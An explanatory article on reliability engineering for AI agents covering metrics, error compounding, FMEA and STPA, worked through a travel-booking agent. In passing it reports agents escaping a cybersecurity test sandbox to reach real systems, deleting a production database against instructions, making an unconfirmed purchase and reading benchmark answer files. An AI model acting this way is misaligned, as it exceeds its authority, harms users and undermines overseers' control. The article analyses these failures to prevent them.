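# Reliability Engineering for AI Agents: Harnesses, Guardrails and Graduated Autonomy

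## What reliability engineering is and what changes when the system is an AI agent

Reliability engineering is the branch of engineering that deals with how systems fail. Reliability engineers define what counts as a failure, measure how often failures happen, and build the tests, barriers and release procedures that keep failures rare and limit their damage. They define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated period under stated conditions. A pump with a reliability of 0.99 over one year at a given pressure and temperature has a 1% chance of failing within the year under those conditions, but that figure doesn't apply if the pump runs hotter.

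Engineers are now adapting this practice to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools. Tools are programs that read or change something outside the model. Most of the methods come from two older traditions.

Safety-critical engineering is practiced in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and process control, where a single failure can kill people. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys its standards for ideas that carry over to agents. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically and targets no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets mandatory response times for the digital computers in reactors and models thousands of ways a reactor might fail.

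The other tradition, site reliability engineering, developed around large online services. *The CASE Framework* (2026) lists its main tools, including service level objectives (targets for the share of requests that must meet a standard), error budgets (the number of failures such a target allows), postmortems that look for causes without assigning blame, and chaos engineering, in which engineers break things on purpose to see whether the safeguards work. Its attitude to failure differs from aviation's. Web service operators accept some failures and manage the rate, because if the service drops one request in ten thousand, the user can reload the page. Agents seem to need both attitudes, because most of their mistakes are minor but a few are very serious.

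### A booking agent and its checks

Suppose a travel company runs a customer-service agent with separate tools for looking up, changing and refunding bookings. A customer writes that the airline cancelled her Friday flight and asks for her money back. The model only produces text. Other software gives it her message and the company's refund rules, reads its output, runs the lookup it requests, feeds the result back, and then does the same for the refund. This software is the harness, which is everything around the model that turns it into an agent, including the loop, the tools and the permissions.

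A check is any mechanism that can catch, stop, correct or reverse an agent's error, whether a test, a filter, a permission rule or a person. Its catch rate, written *c*, is the share of errors that it detects and corrects or stops. A guardrail is a check that limits what an agent may take in, put out or do while it runs, such as a rule that blocks refunds above $500 without a supervisor's approval. A nightly comparison of refunds against the airline's list of cancelled flights is a check but not a guardrail, because it happens after the refunds have been paid.

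*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) adopts three further terms from classical dependable computing. A fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a breach of the promised service. Suppose the lookup tool returns a date as 04/05 (a fault), the agent then records the wrong flight in its working notes (an error), and the company refunds a flight that flew (a failure). If the notes are corrected before the refund goes out, no failure occurs. Most of the apparatus around an agent exists to stop errors from becoming failures.

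### What a reliability claim has to contain

The claim "the booking agent is 98% reliable" can't be tested as it stands. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) write in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a valid claim needs a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence, which they draw as the corners of a "reliability triangle".

The definition of failure has to cover more than wrong answers. Pan and colleagues include policy violations, unauthorised actions and privacy breaches, so an agent that refunds the right sum after opening another customer's record has failed. They count it as a success when an agent lacks support for a conclusion and abstains or hands the case to a person. That is sensible, but an agent that hands over everything would never fail. As Wang and colleagues observe, stopping can preserve safety while blocking completion, so the two need separate measures. The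 travel company would have to state both how many requests the agent must finish and how many it may get wrong.

The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim holds. For the booking agent, it might cover single travellers who write in English about bookings made on the company's own site while the payment service is working normally. A group booking made through an agency is outside this envelope, and a good record with single travellers is weak evidence of how the agent would handle it.

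Evidence comes from tests before release and from monitoring afterwards. Earlier results may no longer apply once the company changes the prompt, the model, a tool or a policy, so Pan and colleagues want it to document each change and retest whatever the change affects.

Reliability in this sense is separate from capability. Imagine two booking agents that each score 90% on the same benchmark. The first fails on every group booking but no others, while the second fails on a random tenth of all bookings. The company can deploy the first by routing group bookings to staff, but it has no such fix for the second. Rabanser and colleagues add that a less capable system can be highly reliable within the range of tasks it can handle, while a more capable one is not.

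Reliability is also separate from alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right goals. An agent that consistently refuses valid compensation claims because it was rewarded for low payouts may still be reliable by its owner's written standard. How far reliability extends is less settled. Rabanser's group restricts it to natural variation and incidental faults, excluding deliberate attacks and value alignment. Pan's group defines it more widely and counts as reliability failures the 2026 cases in which agents under cybersecurity evaluation reached real systems, because the agents had operated outside the stated test limits. The wider definition makes someone responsible for such events, but it also groups an agent that misread a date with one that escaped its sandbox, and the remedies have little in common.

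### What is new about agents

A booking agent that receives the same message twice can issue a refund the first time and a voucher the second. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations can add to the variation. Safety-critical engineering relies heavily on determinism, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so some of its methods don't apply to agents. Passing a test once shows that an agent can succeed, but engineers need repeated runs to estimate how likely it is to do so.

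Agents also fail without returning an error. A broken web server typically returns an error code, which site reliability engineers count, but an agent that refunds the wrong person still gets the response "refund accepted". For this reason, *The CASE Framework* extends reliability for agents beyond availability to include decision quality and faithful task completion, which are much harder to measure. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

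Runs that pass can also hide damage. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The same team's safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. The count is rough because language models did the final judging and disagreed with each other more on this question than on any other, but the individual cases are hard to dispute. Checks can also fail silently. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one agent system in production, reports that the system's operators found 67 of their own checks had been running on empty strings for months.

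A company that deploys an agent often rents the model from a vendor. The vendor can replace the model or adjust the filters around it, whereas a pump maker doesn't suddenly change the parts of a pump already in use. Wang and colleagues found an example of this dependence in the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one model directs several others. In 26 of those runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the directing model, and the harness then output a final answer that no agent had written. The people who first labelled those 26 failures had mostly blamed one of the other agents.

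Agents also act on the outside world, where mistakes can be hard to undo. Rabanser and colleagues cite two cases in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Ordinary software recovers from many faults by restoring a saved state or trying again. Restoring the booking agent's memory does not bring the money back, and trying again could make the travel company pay twice. Conventional systems prevent such duplicates by attaching a unique key to each request, so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. But an agent's model writes the request afresh, perhaps with a different note or a rounded amount, and a key derived from the original text may no longer match. In UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark that Wang's team cites, naive retries after a lost acknowledgement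 duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials.

### How small errors compound

A single refund takes the booking agent five or six steps, while rebooking every passenger on a cancelled flight might take a hundred. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *N* steps succeed with probability *p*^*N*. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all hundred succeed is about 37%, and the chance is already below one half for a task of 69 steps.

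A check after every step can make the whole task more likely to succeed. If the agent errs at a rate *e* = 1 − *p* per step and the check repairs a share *c* of the errors, the remaining error rate is *e*(1 − *c*), and a task of *N* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*N*. With *e* = 1% and *c* = 0.9, the remaining rate is 0.1% per step, and a hundred-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

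| Steps in the task | No check | Check repairs 50% of errors | Check repairs 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 82% |

Only the product *e*(1 − *c*) enters the formula. A check that repairs nine in ten errors therefore improves reliability as much as switching to a model that errs one tenth as often, and it may be much easier to build.

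Versions of this calculation are common in writing about agents. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), for example, attributes near-systematic failure on long tasks to small error rates that compound over dependent steps. But real agents violate most of the simple formula's assumptions: that steps are independent and equally hard, that the agent can't recover from an error later in the run, and that the check introduces no errors and misses errors at random.

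Errors at successive steps are far from independent. In the software-engineering runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of that gap must come from hard tasks, which produce many errors whether or not one leads to another. But an experiment cited by Wang and colleagues suggests that earlier errors also cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, inserted mistakes into the record of earlier steps, and found that accuracy on later steps fell.

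When errors cluster, more runs finish without an error, but the others go wrong repeatedly. If the error rate is 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If errors at that rate were independent, 25% of 28-step runs, the average length in the software set, would be error-free. With clustering, the figure is 43%. In the running example used by Wang's team, an agent in a simulated software company needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

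Assuming that agents never recover from a mistake is too pessimistic on average. Rahman and colleagues found that 30.5% of runs with an identifiable first mistake still solved the task. The rate was 72% for software-engineering agents, because they could use failing tests and error messages to find the problem, and 19% for computer-use agents, which had poorer feedback.

The formula *p*^*N* omits recovery. Wang's team shows how much recovery can matter with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of final failure. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, about 60% survive. These parameters are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to data.

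An agent can't be relied on to provide that recovery by itself. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of work on long tasks, reports that models correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. Much of that evidence comes from models now several generations old, but Rahman's newer runs are consistent with it. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. The booking agent is probably closer to the computer-use cases than to the coding ones, because a payment service confirms a refund whether or not it is correct.

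The table's figures for a check that catches 90% of errors hold only if the check's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they are independent, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If a second copy of the booking agent's model reviews the refund and sees the same 04/05, it may well misread the date in the same way.

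## Measuring how reliably an agent behaves

Engineers can state a pump's reliability as a single probability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that nobody can yet do this for AI agents in general. The calculation needs an agreed definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and stable operating conditions. An agent that browses the web or answers the public has none of these. They instead use twelve metrics, in four groups, to measure aspects of behaviour that an average success rate leaves out. Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task turn out alike, and robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence tracks its success, and safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

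The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA poses 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and an answer has to match the key. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk. A language model plays the customer, and the agent passes if the booking database ends up in the right state. The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page on τ-bench, the others had problems such as an answer key that contained wrong passenger details or required a cancellation the airline's policy forbade.

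Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The group also ran the tasks with five paraphrases of each instruction, with faults injected into 20% of tool calls, and with the data in a different format. It publishes the scores in Princeton's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which includes a *Benchmark* page on GAIA. All metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

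### Consistency

Suppose two agents each have 80% accuracy on a set of tasks. Agent A always solves the same 80% of the tasks and fails the rest, while Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on any attempt.

One way to separate agents A and B is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* repeated attempts at the same task. Rabanser and colleagues credit it to Yao and colleagues, who also built τ-bench. Pass^5 is 0.80 for agent A and 0.8^5, or 0.33, for agent B. Pass@k instead counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so with five attempts agent B scores 0.9997 and agent A 0.80. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try five solutions and keep the one that works, but it doesn't suit an airline, which can't issue five refunds and keep the correct one. Pan and colleagues would make the repeated test stricter by requiring each attempt to leave the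 stored data correct and cause no side effects.

The Princeton metric for outcome consistency starts from the share of runs in which the agent solved task *t*, written *p̂ₜ*, and averages over all *T* tasks:

C_out = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂ₜ* − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if the runs split evenly. Agent A scores 1, and agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

This formula corrects an error that four readers found in the preprint. The preprint's version divided an estimate of the population variance by the largest variance possible at the observed success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. For five runs, that estimate is 1.25 times the variance actually observed, so any task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software raised to zero. A task solved in four runs out of five therefore scored the same as one solved in two. The new formula gives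 them 0.36 and 0.04. Consistency figures from the preprint aren't comparable with the later ones.

The corrected score is still too high for inconsistent agents when there are few runs. With only five attempts per task, agent B will solve many tasks five times out of five by luck, and its expected score is about 0.49 instead of 0.36. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would average 0.2 instead of 0. Princeton's score describes the observed runs and doesn't estimate what more runs would show. That is reasonable, but small differences between agents shouldn't carry much weight.

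Three further metrics cover how the agent gets to its result. The first compares the mix of action types across runs using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The second compares the order of actions by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. If the booking agent looks up the booking, checks the refund rules and pays in one run, but checks the rules first in the next, the mix is identical and scores 1. The order scores 0.33 because matching the two three-step sequences takes two edits. The third, resource consistency, is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of cost, time or tool calls divided by its mean, averaged over the resources measured.

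On GAIA, outcome consistency ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, got only 12.9% of the questions right but tied for the highest consistency score because it mostly failed the same questions every time. The formula counts consistent failure as highly as consistent success, so the score means little without accuracy or pass^k. The paper reports that small models are often as consistent as large ones or more so, and suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Low accuracy may also be part of the explanation. An agent with 12.9% accuracy fails too often to vary much and can't score below 0.55 on this formula, whereas an agent with 50% accuracy can score 0.

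The agents chose similar actions from run to run but in varying order. On GAIA, scores for consistency in the mix of actions ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, and scores for consistency in their order ranged from 0.53 to 0.79. The paper interprets this "what but not when" pattern as a sign of unstable planning. But by definition the order score can never exceed the mix score, so only the size of the gap is evidence. Resource use also varied widely on GAIA. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency of resource use, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the mean. This variation makes it difficult to budget for such an agent even when its answers are right.

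The group set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero for every model that supported it. The remaining variation came from sources such as hardware rounding differences. Many deployments use a higher temperature because it can improve accuracy, and the group warns that its results may overstate the consistency of agents in those deployments.

### Robustness

Each robustness metric is a ratio of accuracies, capped at 1:

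R = min(accuracy under changed conditions / baseline accuracy, 1)

An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 60% when the instructions are reworded has a prompt robustness of 0.75, the second rate divided by the first. Because of this division, a low success rate alone doesn't lower the score. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku solved only a fifth of the tasks but had a prompt robustness of 1.00.

The paraphrases imitated the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and missing articles. One GAIA question about the population of France's capital became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". Prompt robustness on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so the most sensitive agent lost a third of its accuracy to rewording that kept the meaning the same. On τ-bench, most recent models lost little. The authors think the narrow set of valid actions limits the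 harm, because a slightly misread refund request still leads to the refund tool. Misreading a research question, even slightly, can start the agent on the wrong search, and every later step builds on it.

Scores were mostly close to 1 when tools failed or formats changed, for example when data fields were renamed or 14:00 became 2:00 PM. The authors find it counterintuitive that models cope with real technical failures but struggle with changes in wording.

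The fault test may have been too gentle to support that contrast. In the paper's pseudocode, the software that injects a fault into a tool call also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiment worked that way, only about one injected fault in ten reached the agent, or roughly 2% of all tool calls. A booking agent making six calls would usually have encountered no faults. Even so, GPT-5.2 lost 38% of its baseline accuracy on GAIA under faults. The authors acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in deployment and omit database migrations and new versions of a tool's interface.

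### Predictability

If the booking agent could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong, the travel company could send those to staff and let the agent handle the rest. The Princeton group asked each agent, after it finished a task, to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. Another method is to examine the probabilities inside the model, but most companies that rent a model can't see them.

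Calibration is whether stated confidence matches the success rate. An agent that reports 80% confidence on a large group of tasks should solve 80% of them. The metric sorts the runs into *B* bins by confidence and takes the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of runs in each bin:

P_cal = 1 − Σ (*n_b*/*N*) |accuracy in bin *b* − mean confidence in bin *b*|

Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The metric, called the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is the share of all possible success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Confidence that carries no information gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

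An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose two booking agents each get 80% of refunds right. The first reports 80% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is no better than chance, so the company can't tell which refunds to review. The second reports 60% whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong. Its calibration score is only 0.58, but the company could catch every error by sending refunds below 55% to staff.

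The framework measures overall predictability with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success is 1 and failure is 0. The score rewards both calibration and discrimination, but it can be misleading when deciding which cases to review. The first booking agent scores 0.84 and the second 0.82, although only the second agent's confidence helps the company make that decision.

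The Brier score also depends on accuracy. An agent with success rate *p* that always reports *p* as its confidence scores 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which rises from 0.75 to 0.84 as accuracy goes from 50% to 80%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 for predictability on τ-bench with an accuracy of 79.5%. It would have scored 0.837 if it had reported 79.5% confidence after every task. Much of the apparent improvement in recent models' self-knowledge could therefore come from their failing less often, so calibration and discrimination are more informative when considered separately.

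Calibration has improved a good deal in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where the most accurate agent, at 79.2% accuracy, had a discrimination score of only 0.57. The paper also measured accuracy after setting aside the least confident answers. On τ-bench, this helped most models no more than setting aside answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. τ-bench covers customer service, where the travel company would most like to use confidence for routing, so the result is discouraging, though 26 tasks are too few to be conclusive.

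### Safety and the risk score

For safety, a language model (GPT-4o) read the record of each run and looked for broken rules. On τ-bench, the rules covered unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong amounts, missing identity checks, exposure of other customers' data, and giving in to customers who pressed for exceptions. Compliance (S_comp) is the share of tasks with no violation. Where there was one, the worst violation in the task received a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and harm severity (S_harm) is 1 minus the average of those weights. The combined score subtracts the risk from 1:

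R_Saf = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation] = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm)

Suppose one booking agent has a 1% chance per task of a violation with severity 1, such as deleting a customer's records. Another has a 4% chance of a violation with severity 0.25, such as a slightly wrong refund. The risk is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for the first and 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 for the second, so both score 0.99. Few companies would be indifferent between them. The two parts of the score show the difference. The first agent scores 0.99 on compliance and 0 on harm severity, while the second scores 0.96 and 0.75.

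The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because averaging would let good behaviour on ordinary tasks make up for a rare catastrophe. Any fall in safety is instead treated separately, as a hard constraint. The severity scale has a similar weakness. Its top weight is only four times its lowest, so a deleted database counts the same as four minor errors. Pan and colleagues use the same risk formula but point out that severity in agents is often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few failures account for most of the damage. A company with real costs could replace the weights with sums of money.

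On GAIA, no agent broke a rule in more than about 2% of tasks. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 6.4%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but GPT-5.5's had an average weight of 0.6, somewhat above medium. GPT-5.5 solved far more tasks than GPT-5.2 but broke rules no less often (GPT-5.2 did so in 5.1% of cases).

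### How much reliability has improved

The table compares three of the models. Its τ-bench figures come from three Princeton pages, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
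| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Fault robustness | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability (without safety) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

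Between GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, while outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. The overall score rose by 0.07, mostly because GPT-5.5 no longer lost accuracy when tools failed. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA.

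Whether the improvement in reliability counts as small depends partly on the scale. Averaged over both benchmarks, overall reliability runs from 0.69 for the weakest agent to 0.87 for the best, which looks modest next to a rise in accuracy from 17% to 75%. Measured as distance from a perfect score, however, the best agent's shortfall is 0.13, less than half the weakest agent's 0.31. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, so accuracy and reliability are clearly related in this sample. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that outcome consistency and discrimination have lagged behind accuracy on open-ended tasks.

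The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so the results don't directly cover anything released since. A separate test of models from that generation supports the same conclusion. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports pass^5 for 18 models on the company's own benchmark of routine business tasks. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 52%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best model with openly available weights, at 33%. On the most generous scoring, GPT-5.5 reached only about 60%. If that scoring counts tasks solved at least once in five runs, then GPT-5.5 never solved most of the tasks it failed, and it lacked capability more than consistency. Toloka sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it benefits when models look unfinished.

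The Princeton group also had to fix leaks in its own test. In an earlier version, GAIA agents could open a file containing the correct answers, infer the benchmark's name from a file path, or find a copy of the answers online. An agent that finds the answers will be both accurate and consistent, so these leaks can inflate reliability scores as well as accuracy. The group closed all three before publishing its final results. When it compared the full τ-bench with the cleaned version, it found that tasks with errors in their answer keys had instead made agents look overconfident, because correct, confident answers were counted as wrong.

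### Objections to the framework

If models become capable enough, they might become reliable without separate work on reliability. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report full confidence every time. The paper accepts this but replies that it holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models don't reach on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve. Its best argument is the case of agents A and B, which are equally accurate but behave very differently.

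But the objection has some force well before an agent reaches perfect accuracy. Outcome consistency can range from 0.36 to 1 at 80% accuracy, but only from 0.81 to 1 at 95%, so the metric can distinguish less between agents as they improve. Differences in consistency still matter to a company, which can route failures to staff only if it knows which cases will fail.

Consistency also isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is a poor one, and an agent that always follows the same steps may get stuck when one of its tools is down. Users of the framework can leave out or reweight any metric that conflicts with their purpose. That answers the objection for a company assessing its own agent, but it makes the overall score less useful for ranking agents made for different jobs.

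The authors concede two limitations of the experiment. First, they ran each benchmark with only one harness, so each score reflects both the model and the harness, and a different harness might change the ranking. They plan to test others, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Second, they used GPT-4o to judge safety. It was much older than the newest models it assessed, and any violations it missed would have raised the models' compliance scores. In future work, they plan to check its judgments against those of human reviewers, and doing this for a sample would show how large the problem is.

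Nobody has yet shown that agents with higher scores on these metrics cause fewer incidents in real use. The paper reviews three public incidents, including one in which a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and argues that testing with these metrics could have revealed each weakness before release. For the chatbot, calibration tests might have shown that it was confident when wrong. This is plausible, but it's easy to match a metric to a failure that has already happened. The paper also warns that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying problems. It recommends minimum scores as one condition for release, with higher minimums for agents that act without human review.

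### Recoverability and governability

Pan and colleagues keep the four Princeton dimensions and add two for agents that change things outside themselves or retain memory. One of these is recoverability, which is whether a failure can be detected, stopped, reversed or contained. They propose measuring the average time to detect a failure, the average time to repair it, and how often attempts to restore the earlier state succeed. Suppose a fault makes the booking agent issue ten wrong refunds an hour. If the company notices after half an hour, it has five refunds to recover, but if it notices only at the nightly comparison twelve hours later, it has 120. The agent's accuracy and its risk score per task are the same in both cases.

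Governability is whether people can audit and constrain the agent's decisions over time. After a disputed refund, the travel company should be able to find out which version of the model approved it, what information the agent had, and which rule allowed the payment. If a customer has the right to have her data deleted, the company must also be able to remove it from the agent's memory and from anything the agent derived from it.

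Rabanser and colleagues exclude uptime and ease of repair because these depend more on the infrastructure around an agent than on its behaviour. Pan and colleagues instead assess the whole deployed system, including the people who oversee it. The narrower approach makes sense for comparing models, but a company that has to recover the money needs the wider one. Pan and colleagues also extend the existing dimensions to the agent's reasoning, so that a correct refund based on an invented policy counts as a failure. This is difficult to test because, as they note, the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer. Their two added dimensions so far consist of questions to ask about a system and a few candidate measures, and they report no scores for any agent.

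## Testing before deployment: failure analysis, fault injection and sample size

A benchmark reveals only the failures that its tasks provoke. Before the travel company lets its booking agent pay refunds, its engineers need to work out how the agent could cause harm, provoke those failures on purpose, and judge how much confidence a test with no failures justifies.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

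Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a systematic way to list how a system can fail. Engineers divide the system into parts or steps and ask how each could go wrong. For each failure mode, they record the likely causes, the effect, the sign that would reveal it, and the control that would prevent or limit it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts FMEA with fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted outcome, such as a customer losing money, and works back to the causes.

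The list usually contains more failure modes than anyone can fix at once, so engineers rank them. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) describes the method radiotherapy specialists use. Experts score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe its effects are, and how likely it is to go undetected. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and start with the failure modes that have the highest numbers.

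Suppose the engineers score a refund to the wrong passenger 3 for occurrence, 6 for severity and 9 for detectability. The detectability score is high because the payment service reports success whether or not the refund goes to the right person. The risk priority number is 3 × 6 × 9 = 162. An outage of the payment service happens more often, but everybody notices it, so its number is 6 × 4 × 1 = 24. Scoring detectability suits agents well because so many of their failures are silent.

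The risk priority number is less exact than it looks. The scores are expert judgments on an ordinal scale, where a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so their product has no firm meaning. A deleted customer database (1 × 10 × 2) could get the same number as a misspelt confirmation email (5 × 2 × 2). One way to avoid this problem is to base the response on severity. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent failures into four severity levels taken from a US military standard. A failure at the top level halts automated processing, and one at the next level requires a person to review the result before anyone relies on it.

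Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI by looking for failures at four levels. Component failures include wrong predictions, broken tools and changed data formats. Operational loop failures occur when the agent picks the wrong tool, relies on outdated memory, skips a check or retries without limit. Agent conduct failures are actions that breach the agent's authority or its duties of honesty, privacy and safety. Network and governance failures come from how agents and people are organised, for example when a reviewer sees only a summary of the case. The table shows one failure at each level for the booking agent.

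| Level | Failure mode | Cause | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The agent reads the fare as zero | The airline renamed a data field | A sudden run of $0 refunds | Software compares each reply with the expected format and stops on a mismatch |
| Operational loop | The agent pays the same refund twice | The payment service's confirmation got lost | Two refunds on one booking within minutes | The agent has to look up the refund's status before retrying |
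| Agent conduct | The agent opens another customer's record | The lookup tool gives access to every booking | The record doesn't belong to the customer in the chat | The tool returns only that customer's bookings |
| Network and governance | A reviewing agent approves a refund for a flight that flew | Both agents use the same model and the same summary | The reviewer almost never disagrees | The reviewer fetches the airline's record itself |

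Loop failures are easy to confuse with conduct failures. Paying a refund twice after a timeout is a loop failure, because the agent was allowed to pay refunds but had a bad retry rule. Opening a stranger's record is a conduct failure. The agent may have followed every rule for retrying and stopping, and the remedy is to narrow its permissions.

A single incident can involve all four levels. Pan's group uses the 2026 cybersecurity evaluations as an example. The agent found a route out of its test environment (component), kept going past the intended boundary (loop) and affected real systems without authority (conduct), which exposed weak oversight of the test (governance). Calling the discovery of that route a component failure seems odd, and other analysts might well classify it differently. The levels are more useful for helping engineers look in places they might otherwise miss than for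 counting incidents.

The governance level matters because a change that improves performance can make governance worse. Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Xu and colleagues on agents that delegate work to other agents. In some hierarchies, longer delegation chains led to more violations of authority even when they completed more of the work.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in the *STPA Handbook* that looking for failed components isn't enough, because accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components that all work. *STAMP Intro* (2019), a set of slides on her approach, describes rental cars with a system that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. When people took the cars on a ferry, the ship's movement triggered the system and nobody could drive them off at the port. The system was reliable, since it did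 what its designers intended, but it caused a problem in that setting.

Leveson's method for finding such cases is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). It treats safety as a problem of control. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps, which the travel company could apply as follows:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** One loss is paying for something the customer still has. The corresponding hazard is a refund going out while the customer keeps a seat.
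2. **Model the control structure.** The engineers draw who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. The agent commands the payment service and receives booking records, while a supervisor can stop the agent.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, they ask when it would be harmful to give it, to omit it, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it for too long.
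4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They work out how each unsafe action could come about.

Suppose the airline automatically rebooks passengers after a cancellation but takes an hour to update their records. A customer asks for a refund during that hour. The lookup tool returns the outdated record, the agent applies the refund rule correctly, and the customer ends up with both a refund and a new seat. Delayed feedback caused the error even though no component failed. The company could prevent this by checking the airline's rebooking system directly or by holding refunds for an hour.

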